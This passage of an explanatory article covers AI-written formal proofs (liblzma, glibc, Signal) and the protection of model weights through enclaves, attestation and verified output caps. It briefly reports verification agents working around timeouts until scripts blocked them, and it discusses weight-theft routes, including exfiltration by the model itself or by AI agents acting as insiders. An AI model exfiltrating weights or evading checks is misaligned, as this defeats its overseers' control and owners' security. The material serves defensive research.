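The new harnesses treat the input as a list of instructions. In the stream example, the harness takes two bytes at a time. One byte selects an operation (open, read or close a stream), and the other supplies a number, such as how many bytes to read. If the operation isn't allowed at that point, the harness skips it. Each input then corresponds to a program that uses the library only in allowed ways, and a proof for all inputs would cover all these programs. The proof would fail for the faulty read function, because some input makes the harness read 40 bytes twice.

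The difficult part is to find out what counts as legal. An AI agent reads the library's code and documentation and extracts the rules, and another writes the rules about call order in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example:

G(close → X(¬read W open))

G means "at every point", X means "from the next step" and W means "until". The rule is that after a stream closes, a program may not read until it opens one again. Lim and colleagues checked the results against the documentation and report that this needed only light inspection. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries for secure connections, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for them would be too large to review properly.

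Lim and colleagues say that such a harness covers "every well-behaved client", which is too strong even for their own example. That harness stores the length of a stream in a single byte, so it never opens one longer than 255 bytes, and it never requests more than 63 bytes at a time. It also closes the current stream before opening another, although Lim and colleagues list using several streams at once as a legal case that fuzz tests miss. The harness would also miss a fault that required two open streams or a long one.

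The harnesses are already useful because developers can run them as ordinary fuzz tests, which Lim and colleagues report revealed new bugs. Proving them is harder. A proof can follow the program from one call to the next if the order of calls is fixed, but if any number of calls can come in any legal order, it needs an invariant about the library's state between calls. For the stream, the invariant would be h.pos ≤ h.cap, which the faulty function breaks. Real libraries keep linked structures in memory and exchange buffers with their callers, and Claude would have to find invariants for all of this in machine code. Lim and colleagues published the harnesses as a challenge for others to prove.

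### A proof for x86 and glibc

A week after Anthropic and Theorem's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about an x86 program that uses glibc. Leip believes this is the first proof to cover such a program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The project began in mid-September and used leading AI models with guidance from experts. Its formal model and proofs are written in Lean.

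Even for a very simple program, glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code as musl does on RISC-V. glibc also contains several versions of common functions and picks one to suit the processor. On Zellic's test machine, the function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps.

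The theorem covers every run that reaches the programmer's code, and each such run has to end in a specified way. The program may crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, although the theorem restricts what it can do before that, such as what it can print. There are several further assumptions:

- The processor is the same model as the one in the test machine.
- Linux never refuses a request for memory.
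- No other program interferes with the process.
- Nobody has changed glibc's settings.

Because glibc chooses its code by processor, the same program on a different x86 chip may run instructions that the proof doesn't cover. Such processor-specific versions can have their own bugs, as the one in curve25519-dalek's AVX-512 code shows. Zellic's models, like Theorem's, cover only single-threaded programs that load no other code. The proof shows that verifying programs on x86 with glibc is feasible, but Anthropic and Theorem's project covers far more programs.

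### Human control of the specifications for liblzma

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) let AI agents write the proofs but kept humans in charge of the specifications. The library liblzma compresses and decompresses data for xz-utils, a package that many Linux systems include. In 2024 somebody planted a backdoor in xz-utils through its build and release files. Proving that the program was memory-safe or never crashed would not have exposed the backdoor, because a backdoor can be free of memory errors.

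The team verified 22 functions of the decoder in their C source code instead of their machine code. For each function, people wrote or reviewed a contract and a short model of what the function computes. The agents then tried to prove that the C code meets the contract. They could add lemmas but could not change a definition, a contract or the statement of a theorem. When an agent concluded that a goal could not be proved, it had to report the exact change it wanted, why the change was necessary and why it was true of the C code. A person then decided whether to make the change.

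In one such case, the agent's report led to a corrected loop invariant. The decoder receives its data in chunks and may run out of input halfway through a chunk's header. It then returns and resumes from the same place on the next call, so the invariant must also describe the half-read header.

These proofs were also very long, so machine code can't be the only reason that Claude's proofs are long. The central function, `lzma_decode`, has 338 lines, which grow to 1,934 when the compiler expands the abbreviations. Its proof has 183,268 lines, or 542 for each of the original 338. Checking a single file could take hours and 20 GB of memory. An agent could write only a few hundred proof steps before reaching the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so the team split large proofs into separate files for different agents and had each agent leave notes for the next. In all, the agents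 needed 1,595 sessions over 70 days.

When an inefficient proof step caused a timeout, the agents sometimes assumed the tools were at fault and tried to work around the problem. The team added scripts that blocked the workaround and reminded the agent of the likely cause.

The verification exposed one fault. When one type of decoder receives no input, the code adds zero to a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) and subtracts one null pointer from another. Most computers would produce the expected zero, but the C standard doesn't define the result, so a compiler may assume that the code never does this.

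The three projects differ in several ways that matter to users:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 | liblzma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the proof | RISC-V machine code | x86 machine code | C source code |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | A statement for each program | Contracts that people wrote or approved |
| Uses of the code covered | Those in the fuzz test | One complete program | Any call that meets the contract |
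| Proof that the code finishes | Yes | Yes, if it gets past start-up | No |
| Trust in the compiler needed | No | No | Yes, unless it is a verified one such as CompCert |

The contracts for liblzma come closer to what Lim and colleagues want than a fuzz test does, because they apply to any caller that meets the preconditions, including one that stops and resumes. But each proof covers only one function and relies on the contracts of the functions it calls. Shlyakhtun and colleagues warn that such a proof doesn't establish that a caller's contract is compatible with a separately maintained contract for the function it calls. Anthropic and Theorem's method avoids these gaps between functions because it treats the whole program as one piece.

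Working on source code also limited the choice of program. Shlyakhtun and colleagues ruled out SQLite, Lua and Brotli because they were too large or used C features that the tools don't support. The original `lzma_decode` jumps into the middle of a loop in a way that the tools can't handle, so the team replaced this with a more regular structure. The proof therefore applies to a modified version of the function. Anthropic and Theorem didn't have this problem because they worked on compiled code, where the compiler had already turned every unusual feature into ordinary instructions.

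## Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's compiled code

Proofs like Claude's are not enough for software that protects conversations, because a messaging program that never crashes can still send every message unencrypted. Users also need to know what an eavesdropper can learn and whether anyone can forge a message. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced proofs of such properties for the messaging app Signal. AI agents at Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to write the proofs, which are about the machine code of libsignal, the library that handles Signal's encryption.

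### Protection before and after a theft

Suppose Alice and Bob write to each other while an attacker controls the network between them. Confidentiality means the attacker can't learn what their messages contain. Authenticity means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, Alice sent it.

Now suppose the attacker copies all the keys on Bob's phone on Wednesday. Forward secrecy protects earlier messages, because Wednesday's keys don't decrypt what the attacker recorded from the network on Tuesday. Post-compromise security makes new messages secret again if the attacker loses access to the phone and doesn't interfere with the conversation for a while.

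Signal provides these protections in two stages. A handshake called PQXDH gives Alice and Bob their first shared key, and a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys.

### The handshake

PQXDH builds on the Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret in public. Alice picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, where everybody knows g and p. Bob picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, so both get the same result:

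(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ (mod p)

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, Alice sends 8, Bob sends 19, and both arrive at 2. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could find a by trying every possibility. Signal instead uses the algorithm Curve25519, which follows the same idea. No known method can break it on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer could.

Bob's phone may be off when Alice first writes, so it leaves some public keys on Signal's server in advance. Alice's phone then does the following:

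1. It downloads Bob's public keys and checks his signature on them.
2. It performs three or four Diffie-Hellman exchanges between her keys and his. Some of them use long-term identity keys, which tie the result to these two people, and some use fresh keys.
3. It sends Bob another secret using a method from the ML-KEM family, which should withstand quantum computers.
4. It mixes all the results into a single key.

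An attacker who records the exchange today and builds a quantum computer in twenty years could break step 2 but would still lack the secret from step 3. However, an attacker who already had a quantum computer during the handshake could impersonate Bob, because the signatures and identity keys rely on the same mathematics as Diffie-Hellman.

### The Triple Ratchet

A mechanical ratchet turns in only one direction. Signal's first ratchet uses a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. From the current chain key cᵢ it produces a message key kᵢ and the next chain key:

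kᵢ = H(cᵢ, 1) and cᵢ₊₁ = H(cᵢ, 2)

The phone encrypts a message with kᵢ and then deletes both kᵢ and cᵢ. A thief who copies c₁₀ can compute k₁₀ and every later key in the chain but can't compute k₉. The chain therefore provides forward secrecy but not post-compromise security.

The second ratchet protects the later keys. Whenever the conversation changes direction, the phones do a new Diffie-Hellman exchange and start a new chain from the result. The thief doesn't know the new secret numbers, so he can't work out the keys that follow. The third ratchet does something similar with post-quantum keys. These are more than a thousand bytes long, so the phones send them in pieces alongside several messages. Signal combines the keys from the old and new ratchets, so an attacker has to break both.

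The first two ratchets together are called the Double Ratchet. Researchers had analysed it for years before Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) found three attacks that weakened or broke its forward secrecy. They confirmed two of the attacks in Signal's main implementation and found the third in the specification. Signal's developers have fixed all three. Because mistakes can occur in either the design or the program, a proof that covers only the design, or shows only that the program follows it, could miss some of them.

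### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers have two main ways to prove that a protocol is secure. A symbolic proof treats the cryptography as perfect. positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification*, the documentation of a small messaging project, explains that the attacker in such a model can intercept, change and send messages but can exploit only flaws in the protocol. The model lists what the attacker can work out, for example:

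from enc(m, k) and k, the attacker gets m

No rule gives m from enc(m, k) alone. Proving that m stays secret means showing that no sequence of rules, however long, leads to m. Adding a rule that gives the exponent a from gᵃ lets the model represent a quantum attacker. Symbolic proofs are good at exposing mistakes in how a protocol combines its messages and keys. But they can't represent an encryption method that leaks one letter of each message or that an attacker can break one time in a thousand.

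A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with a realistic running time. It defines confidentiality through a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. Random guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is how far its success rate differs from 1/2.

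The proof then replaces the real cryptography with ideal versions, one piece at a time. For example, it replaces the key from a Diffie-Hellman exchange with a completely random one. If the attacker noticed the change, it would have broken Diffie-Hellman, and the proof assumes that this succeeds with at most some tiny probability ε. After the last replacement the attacker sees nothing that depends on the message. A simplified bound for a conversation of q messages could look like this:

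advantage ≤ ε₁ + q·(ε₂ + ε₃)

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the chances of breaking the key exchange, the function H and the encryption. If there are about a million messages (2²⁰) and each of these chances is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the advantage is at most about 2⁻⁷⁹. But nobody has proved that Diffie-Hellman is hard to break, so even a computational proof depends on assumptions like this one.

DeepMind's agents produced both kinds. The division below follows EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

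| Kind of proof | Properties | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security of messages | Classical |
| Symbolic | Secrecy of the handshake | One who gets a quantum computer later |

The quantum result is therefore of the cruder kind and covers only the first stage. As EconoTimes describes them, neither result shows that the third ratchet achieves its purpose, which is to restore secrecy against a quantum attacker.

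Some earlier analyses of Signal were proofs on paper. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the DeepMind team found 15 gaps and mistakes in one earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet, though none were faults in Signal's current code. Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a missing step, even one that a human reader may accept because it looks right.

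### From the theorem to the instructions

DeepMind's team had earlier work to build on. For example, Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH from 2023 and then worked on the third ratchet from design to implementation. But most earlier analyses of messaging protocols covered only the design.

The DeepMind team compiled libsignal version 0.105.4 into a small program called libsignal-cli for 64-bit Arm processors, whose instruction set is called AArch64. The proofs cover about 560 KB of the program, or 140,000 instructions. A chain of proof from a protocol down to such instructions works roughly like this:

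1. The security theorem is about a protocol whose steps are mathematical functions, such as cᵢ₊₁ = H(cᵢ, 2).
2. A specification states which bytes the program must read, store and send when it takes each step.
3. A model of the processor states what each instruction does. For example, `add x0, x1, x2` sets the register x0 to (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴ and leaves the other registers for ordinary calculations unchanged.
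4. A proof follows the instructions and shows that they produce the bytes that the specification requires.

If everything the program sends agrees with the protocol, an attacker who sees only the contents of the messages learns no more from the program than from the protocol. Like Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries, this proof doesn't require trusting the compiler.

According to Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. Antipov reports that Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both helped with the specifications, while Gemini agents wrote all the proofs. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it against the approved specification. AI Founders' *Agenti DeepMindu napsali 6,5 milionu řádků důkazů pro Signal* (2026) adds that the system replayed every proof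 in a clean environment and banned two shortcuts: `sorry`, which skips a step, and the option that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, or 46 for each instruction. The results also depend on about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and the model of the processor, and the kernel can't check whether these are right.

Five people ran the agents for four weeks, which is at most 20 person-weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. AI Founders considers this comparison unfair because the team could build on earlier verification of Signal. Google told WIRED that the method needs a lot of computing but hasn't disclosed what it cost, so the cost can't be compared with CryptoProver's $467 for a cryptographic library.

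Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs that connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The qualifier "widely used" is important because Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying security properties in the machine code of protocol implementations for Arm and RISC-V processors. The verified TLS implementation miTLS is even older, but few people use it.

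### Two old bugs

The team found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it examined. To check that the agents could recognise a flaw, the team put two old bugs back into test copies of the program. According to Antipov, one made the program keep an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two people reconnected. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem.

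Such a proof is much better evidence than a failed attempt to verify the buggy program, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough. It also shows that the theorems aren't empty, because a faulty program can violate them.

Still, the team knew both bugs in advance. EconoTimes mentions only symbolic theorems in connection with them, so the test is weak evidence about the computational theorems. In a harder test, outsiders would insert bugs that the people who approved the specifications had never seen.

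### Outside the proof

Signal's apps for Android and iOS are different programs from libsignal-cli, so AI Founders goes too far in describing the verified instructions as the ones that run in phones. VPNLab's editorial team (2026), in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, notes that DeepMind's team compiled its program for Linux and expects the results to carry over to the apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. The technology site 9to5Mac ran the headline "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure", but WhatsApp uses its own software, which DeepMind's team did not examine.

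Several parts of Signal's security also remain outside the theorems:

| Left out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Key generation | The program makes keys that an attacker can guess |
| Timing and power use | An attacker learns secrets by measuring the device |
| Memory safety of the program | A malformed message crashes it |
| Group chats and use on several devices | A key reaches the wrong person or device |
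| Post-quantum authentication | Somebody with a quantum computer impersonates a user |
| Deniability | A recipient can prove to others who wrote a message |

Key generation is a serious omission because every theorem assumes that the attacker can't predict the keys. If Signal's program used too little randomness, an attacker could guess the keys even though the theorems about the rest of the code would still be true.

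The result also applies to only one build, so it can't rule out that another build behaves differently. This happened in Signal's post-quantum ratchet because of the byte-order mistake in libcrux that Kobeissi describes.

Authenticity also has a limit that users may not expect. Proofs of this kind tie messages to whoever holds a certain key, but Alice gets Bob's key from Signal's server. If the server gave her an attacker's key instead, the cryptography would still work, but she would be communicating with the attacker. Signal added an automatic check against this in August 2026, but the DeepMind team did not verify it. Antipov also points out that attackers have connected their own devices to people's encrypted chats without breaking any cryptography.

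### Who can review 26,000 lines

VPNLab quotes Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, as having "even greater confidence" that the code protects users' privacy. Outside cryptographers seem to have published little about the proof so far. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that it "seems like a good thing" and otherwise quoted WIRED and DeepMind. One of Schneier's readers asked who would ever read six million lines of Lean.

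Nobody needs to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, sees this as an important strength because outsiders can run the check themselves instead of trusting DeepMind. People do need to read the 26,000 trusted lines, compared with 4,900 lines in seL4's abstract specification, although that figure doesn't include a model of the processor. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 260 hours to read the trusted lines, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took.

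AI Founders credits people with these lines in its headline, but AI models helped write them. DeepMind states that human experts reviewed every specification, and the team included people suited to this, such as Jonathan Katz, one of the paper's nine authors, who co-wrote a standard cryptography textbook. But those experts worked on the project, and someone who helped shape a definition may not notice what it lacks.

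The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of it for a human to check. If this means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the trusted part. The audit can help people find places to check, but they shouldn't use it to decide what to skip, because an agent that misunderstands forward secrecy could write a wrong definition and see no reason to mark it. A safer way to choose what to check is to have a simple program, with no AI judgement involved, list every definition and assumption that the final theorem's statement uses.

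Different parts of the list need different reviewers. Engineers can test the processor model against a real chip. The security definitions have no such reference, so cryptographers who can read Lean have to judge them. For forward secrecy, they would need to check exactly what the definition lets an attacker get from a stolen phone. If it includes only the saved session, it would miss an old key that the program failed to erase elsewhere in memory. They could also invent bad protocols, such as one that sends its key unencrypted, and check that each violates the definition.

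A second, separately written set of definitions would also help. One possible source is Signal Shot, a project that Lean's developers described in June 2026. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean started it to verify the protocol and its Rust source code. If its participants write their own definitions of Signal's security, someone could try to prove in Lean that those definitions agree with DeepMind's, and reviewers could focus on any disagreement. But the two projects are not completely independent, because Kohli and Chaudhuri both sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a library that Signal Shot uses.

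## The software that can expose model weights

The weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes, whereas a Signal user's secret keys are small and can stay on one phone. A company that sells access to the model has to load the weights onto many servers and send out answers that depend on them. Even so, RAND, a US research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember. Few people who work with a model need to read its weights in full, and the size of the weights makes theft easier to notice or prevent.

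Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. They would need the architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough computing power. Based on RAND's figures, the computing would cost less than a cent per thousand words.

### From storage to the accelerator

Weights can stay encrypted in storage, but no known method computes with encrypted weights fast enough for a large model, so servers have to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company and the maker of Claude, describes how to do this on rented machines without trusting the company that owns them. The design relies on an enclave, a protected part of a machine whose memory the hardware hides even from the operating system. In simplified form, it works like this:

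1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts the data key with a second key. Both results go into ordinary cloud storage. The second key stays in a key management system, which decrypts things on request but never gives out the key.
2. A loader program on the server starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights.
3. The hardware computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. It signs a report that contains this hash and a fresh public key from the enclave. This is attestation.
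4. The enclave sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key management system, which checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs. If it finds it, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's calculations.
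6. Users' questions arrive through a network gateway, and the answers leave through it.

A thief who copies the storage gets only encrypted weights, though they could keep these and try to steal the key or break the encryption later. Taking over the server's operating system shouldn't help much either, because the operating system can't read the enclave's memory.

Step 5 varies by accelerator. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected environment and can receive the weights encrypted. With others, the weights travel from the main processor to the accelerator unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is not completely secure.

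The owner also has to decide where to run the key management system. The cloud company's own system is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit its policy and decrypt the weights outside an enclave. The owner could run the system on its own machine, but would then have to build it securely and write the code that checks attestation reports. The owner could also run it inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this, although it is hard in enclaves that have no permanent storage.

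A tool like AWS's Zelkova could check that a policy lets only the approved enclave decrypt the weights. It would also have to check who can edit the policy, since anyone who can edit it can give themselves access.

### Combining attestation with a proof

Attestation shows which program a server is running but not whether the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which an attacker starts an enclave running an old program with a known flaw. If that program's hash is still on the approved list, the key management system releases the key to an enclave that the attacker can take over.

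A proof shows what a program does but not which machines run it. Binary-level verification works well with attestation because both are about the finished program file:

1. The proof shows that the file with hash h has a certain property.
2. The attestation report shows that the server started the file with hash h.
3. The server therefore has the property, provided that the hardware reports the hash truthfully and behaves as the proof's formal model says.

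Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a different way to connect source code to the file. Every interested party audits the source code, builds the program separately and checks that the results are identical. This would reveal a build machine that secretly added malicious code, but not a compiler bug, because everyone who used the same faulty compiler would get the same faulty file. Trying to prove a property of the file itself would expose the bug if the bug broke that property.

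### The layers and their proofs

An enclave reduces how much software the weights' owner has to trust, but the size of the reduction depends on the design. If the enclave is a whole virtual machine, it has its own operating system, and a flaw in that system can expose the weights. The table lists the main layers that could leak the weights or the key.

| Layer | Rough size | Proved by late 2026 | Not proved |
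|---|---|---|---|
| Root-of-trust firmware | Over 100 commands in the main stage of one project, Caliptra | No public proof of a complete product | Who may issue each command; correct start-up |
| Hypervisor | 10,000 to 16,000 lines for seL4; cloud hypervisors are larger | seL4's C code on one core; the main operations of AWS's isolation engine | seL4 on several cores or with virtual machines on x86; device management in AWS's engine |
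| Operating system | Tens of millions of lines | Small parts, such as Linux's zlib code | Almost everything else |
| Accelerator driver and firmware | Large, and partly secret | No public proof of a complete product | Isolation between users; clearing of memory; disabling of debugging features |
| Key release and attestation | A small service plus cryptographic libraries | Many cryptographic routines; AWS's authorization engine | The whole chain from the hardware's report to the release of the key |
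| Inference server | 269 packages and 1,035 executable files in one standard PyTorch image | Limited properties of some general-purpose libraries | The server itself |
| Network gateway | About 1,200 lines for the handshake of one VPN, WireGuard; AI gateways do much more | Cryptographic routines | Most complete connection software; limits on outgoing data |
| Build tools | Millions of lines for a current version of the compiler GCC | The compiler CompCert; some finished programs, whatever compiler built them | Ordinary compilers; tools that package the program |

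#### Root-of-trust firmware

The root of trust is the first code to run when a server starts. It checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after that. It also signs attestation reports. A flaw in this code could let an attacker forge a report and obtain the key. Manufacturers build part of the code permanently into the chip, so they can't patch that part.

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in three open-source roots of trust: Caliptra, which is designed for data-centre chips; OpenTitan, which is already in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, which checks the firmware of a server's other components. Developers confirmed 64 findings as new security bugs. Some of these were missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker can also do something else, such as tamper with the chip.

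A specification for Caliptra would need to cover permission checks, as one earlier bug shows. The firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to issue them, so unprivileged software could make the chip read or write memory at an address the software specified. The firmware itself never corrupted its memory, so a proof of memory safety would not have revealed the bug. Of 34 known security bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, 15 involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data that could change between a check and its use.

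The agents found at most 17 of those 34 bugs, so we can't conclude from their searches that few bugs remain. A proof could rule out whole classes of bugs. The permanent part of the firmware is an especially good candidate for proof, because nobody will have to repair the proof after an update.

However, an ordinary formal model leaves out a threat this firmware has to resist. Attackers with physical access can disturb a chip so that it skips an instruction or flips a bit. OpenTitan's early start-up code therefore checks some values twice and represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits, instead of 1 and 0. In a model where every instruction works, the second check has no effect, so a version without it would satisfy the same specification. Proving that the safeguards work requires a model in which instructions can fail.

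#### Accelerators and management systems

The accelerator must hold the weights unencrypted, yet its software has some of the weakest formal evidence in the table. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that if a shared accelerator doesn't clear its memory after a task, the next user may be able to read what is left. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a flaw in the driver or firmware could let an attacker turn on debugging features or run another program on the accelerator that reads the protected memory.

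Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. The management zone offers a way around the other protections. Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart them, update their firmware and change their start-up settings remotely. It works independently of the operating system, and researchers have found flaws that gave attackers full remote access to it. A proof about the software that handles the weights therefore has to rule out interference from the management system or include the explicit assumption that there is none.

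The NIST draft recommends "verification-by-design", by which it means early testing, monitoring and compliance checks, not formal proofs. It leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to separate work. It also notes that no established standards exist specifically for AI data-centre security.

#### The inference server

The inference server loads the model and runs it on users' questions. Many servers use PyTorch, a large collection of machine-learning software. Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026) reports that a standard PyTorch image had 269 packages and 161 known vulnerabilities when scanned in January 2026. Chainguard's own version had 132 packages and 3 known vulnerabilities. Chainguard sells such reduced versions, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, removing software that the server doesn't need is also a good first step for anyone planning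 a proof.

The Keystone project aims to build an inference server with machine-checked proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes it as a collaboration that includes Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. ARIA, a British research funding agency, pays for it and expects the teams it funds to use AI heavily. Keystone's stated concerns are attacks that shut the service down and data leaks between customers who share an accelerator. Protecting the weights would need further theorems, because a server could keep customers' data separate and still send the weights to one of them.

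### Attack routes that a proof could close

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3:** criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
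- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them in other settings. RAND doesn't sort them by whether formal verification would help, so the last three columns below are a rough judgement. They assume that a proof covers all the relevant software and that the specification is correct.

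| Category | A proof could close | A proof could help with | Stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws with or without a patch; unknown flaws, singly or in bulk | — | — |
| Stolen credentials | Gaining further privileges | — | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; finding exposed passwords |
| Attacks on access control | Flaws in encryption or login methods; code flaws | Deliberate backdoors | Stolen secret keys |
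| Going around the main protection | — | Wrong settings | Less secure copies; less secure ways to log in |
| Attacks specific to AI | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a system run code | Sabotaged machine-learning components | Reconstructing or imitating the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | — | Wiretaps | Reaching disconnected networks; side channels |
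| Physical access | — | — | All seven routes, from planted devices to military takeover |
| Suppliers | — | Third-party code | Equipment and services; suppliers who hold sensitive information |
| People | — | — | All five routes, including bribery and extortion |

By this count, proofs could close 9 of the 38 routes and help with another 5. Those 9 routes may not account for a quarter of the risk, because some routes are much easier or more common than others. Attackers also combine routes. For example, someone who tricks an employee into revealing a password may still need a software flaw to get from that employee's account to the weights. A proof that removed the flaw would stop this attack, even though it can't prevent the deception. But a well-funded attacker who can't find a flaw may bribe an administrator instead.

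RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. At SL3, RAND wants even authorised staff to use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and that software could be formally verified. Verified software would limit what an ordinary researcher could take, but it would not limit an administrator who can replace it or add a new program to the approved list. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI agents working inside a data centre can act as insiders too.

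The experts disagreed more about side channels, such as signals that leak from equipment, and about how many unknown software flaws the most capable states can use. Proofs would be especially valuable against a large stock of unknown flaws, because defenders can't patch flaws they don't know about. They offer much less protection against side channels, because a proof covers power use or radio signals only if the formal model includes them.

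### Limiting how much can leave

The confidentiality rule for AWS's isolation engine requires that an observer can't distinguish two machines that differ only in their secrets. An inference server can't meet this rule when the weights are the secret, because two servers with different weights will usually give different answers to the same question.

A usable theorem would limit the amount of data that leaves. Let out(W, x, d) be everything a site sends out on day d when its model has weights W and it receives inputs x. The theorem would be:

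for all weights W, inputs x and days d, out(W, x, d) is at most C bytes long

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and C is 10 GB. Sending an uncompressed copy at a steady rate then takes at least 1,000 / 10 = 100 days, and longer if the site also has to answer real questions. The theorem applies whatever the data contains, so an attacker gains nothing by encrypting the weights or hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. It also applies whether the sender is a hacker, an employee or the model itself.

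The part of the system that enforces the limit could be very small:

```
send(packet):
    if length(packet) > cap − used then refuse
    used := used + length(packet)
    transmit(packet)
```

Here `used` counts the bytes sent since the last reset, and the invariant is 0 ≤ used ≤ cap. The first line compares the packet's length with the remaining allowance, because adding the length to `used` first could cause an overflow. If this code runs on a separate device at the edge of the site, the limit still holds when an attacker controls every inference server inside. The theorem would no longer depend on PyTorch or the accelerator driver being correct.

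It would depend on several other things:

- **The clock.** Anyone who can change the date can reset the allowance. Even with a correct clock, an attacker could use one allowance just before midnight and the next just after, which cuts the 100 days to about 98.
- **Restarts.** If switching the device off and on sets `used` to zero, an attacker can keep restarting it.
- **Other exits.** Backups, the management network and links to other data centres all have to go through the device or have limits of their own.
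- **Timing.** The moment at which a packet leaves can carry information. If the attacker can choose among 1,000 moments, each packet carries about 10 extra bits. Sending packets on a fixed schedule prevents this.

The attacker could also steal a smaller copy. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centres increasingly use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If the stolen weights are 16-bit numbers, rounding them to 8 bits halves their size and halves the time needed to steal them to 50 days, though it probably reduces the model's quality somewhat.

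Whether 10 GB a day is enough depends on the service. At six bytes per word, 10 GB holds about 1.7 billion English words, which is plenty for a government department or a research group. A public service with 100 million users who each receive 1,000 words a day sends out 600 GB a day, and at that rate an attacker could copy the weights in less than two days. The company could spread these users over 60 sites, each limited to 10 GB a day. An attacker who controlled one site would again need 100 days, but one who controlled all 60 could send a different part of the weights from each and finish in less than two days.

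RAND's measures for SL4 include hardware-enforced limits on output. Guo and Tomlinson mention gateways with limited data rates for some high-security data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying network equipment so that a server, a program or an AI agent can't upload more than a set amount. It also proposes verified limits on how fast information can pass between AI agents that share a machine. Such limits could matter in a data centre if one of those agents has access to the weights and another has access to the internet.

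Such limits don't stop distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The service sells those answers, and even a small fraction of 10 GB a day is a lot of training data. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging questions and answers to detect suspicious patterns, but a customer collecting training data can look much like an ordinary heavy user.

### How much work the proofs would take

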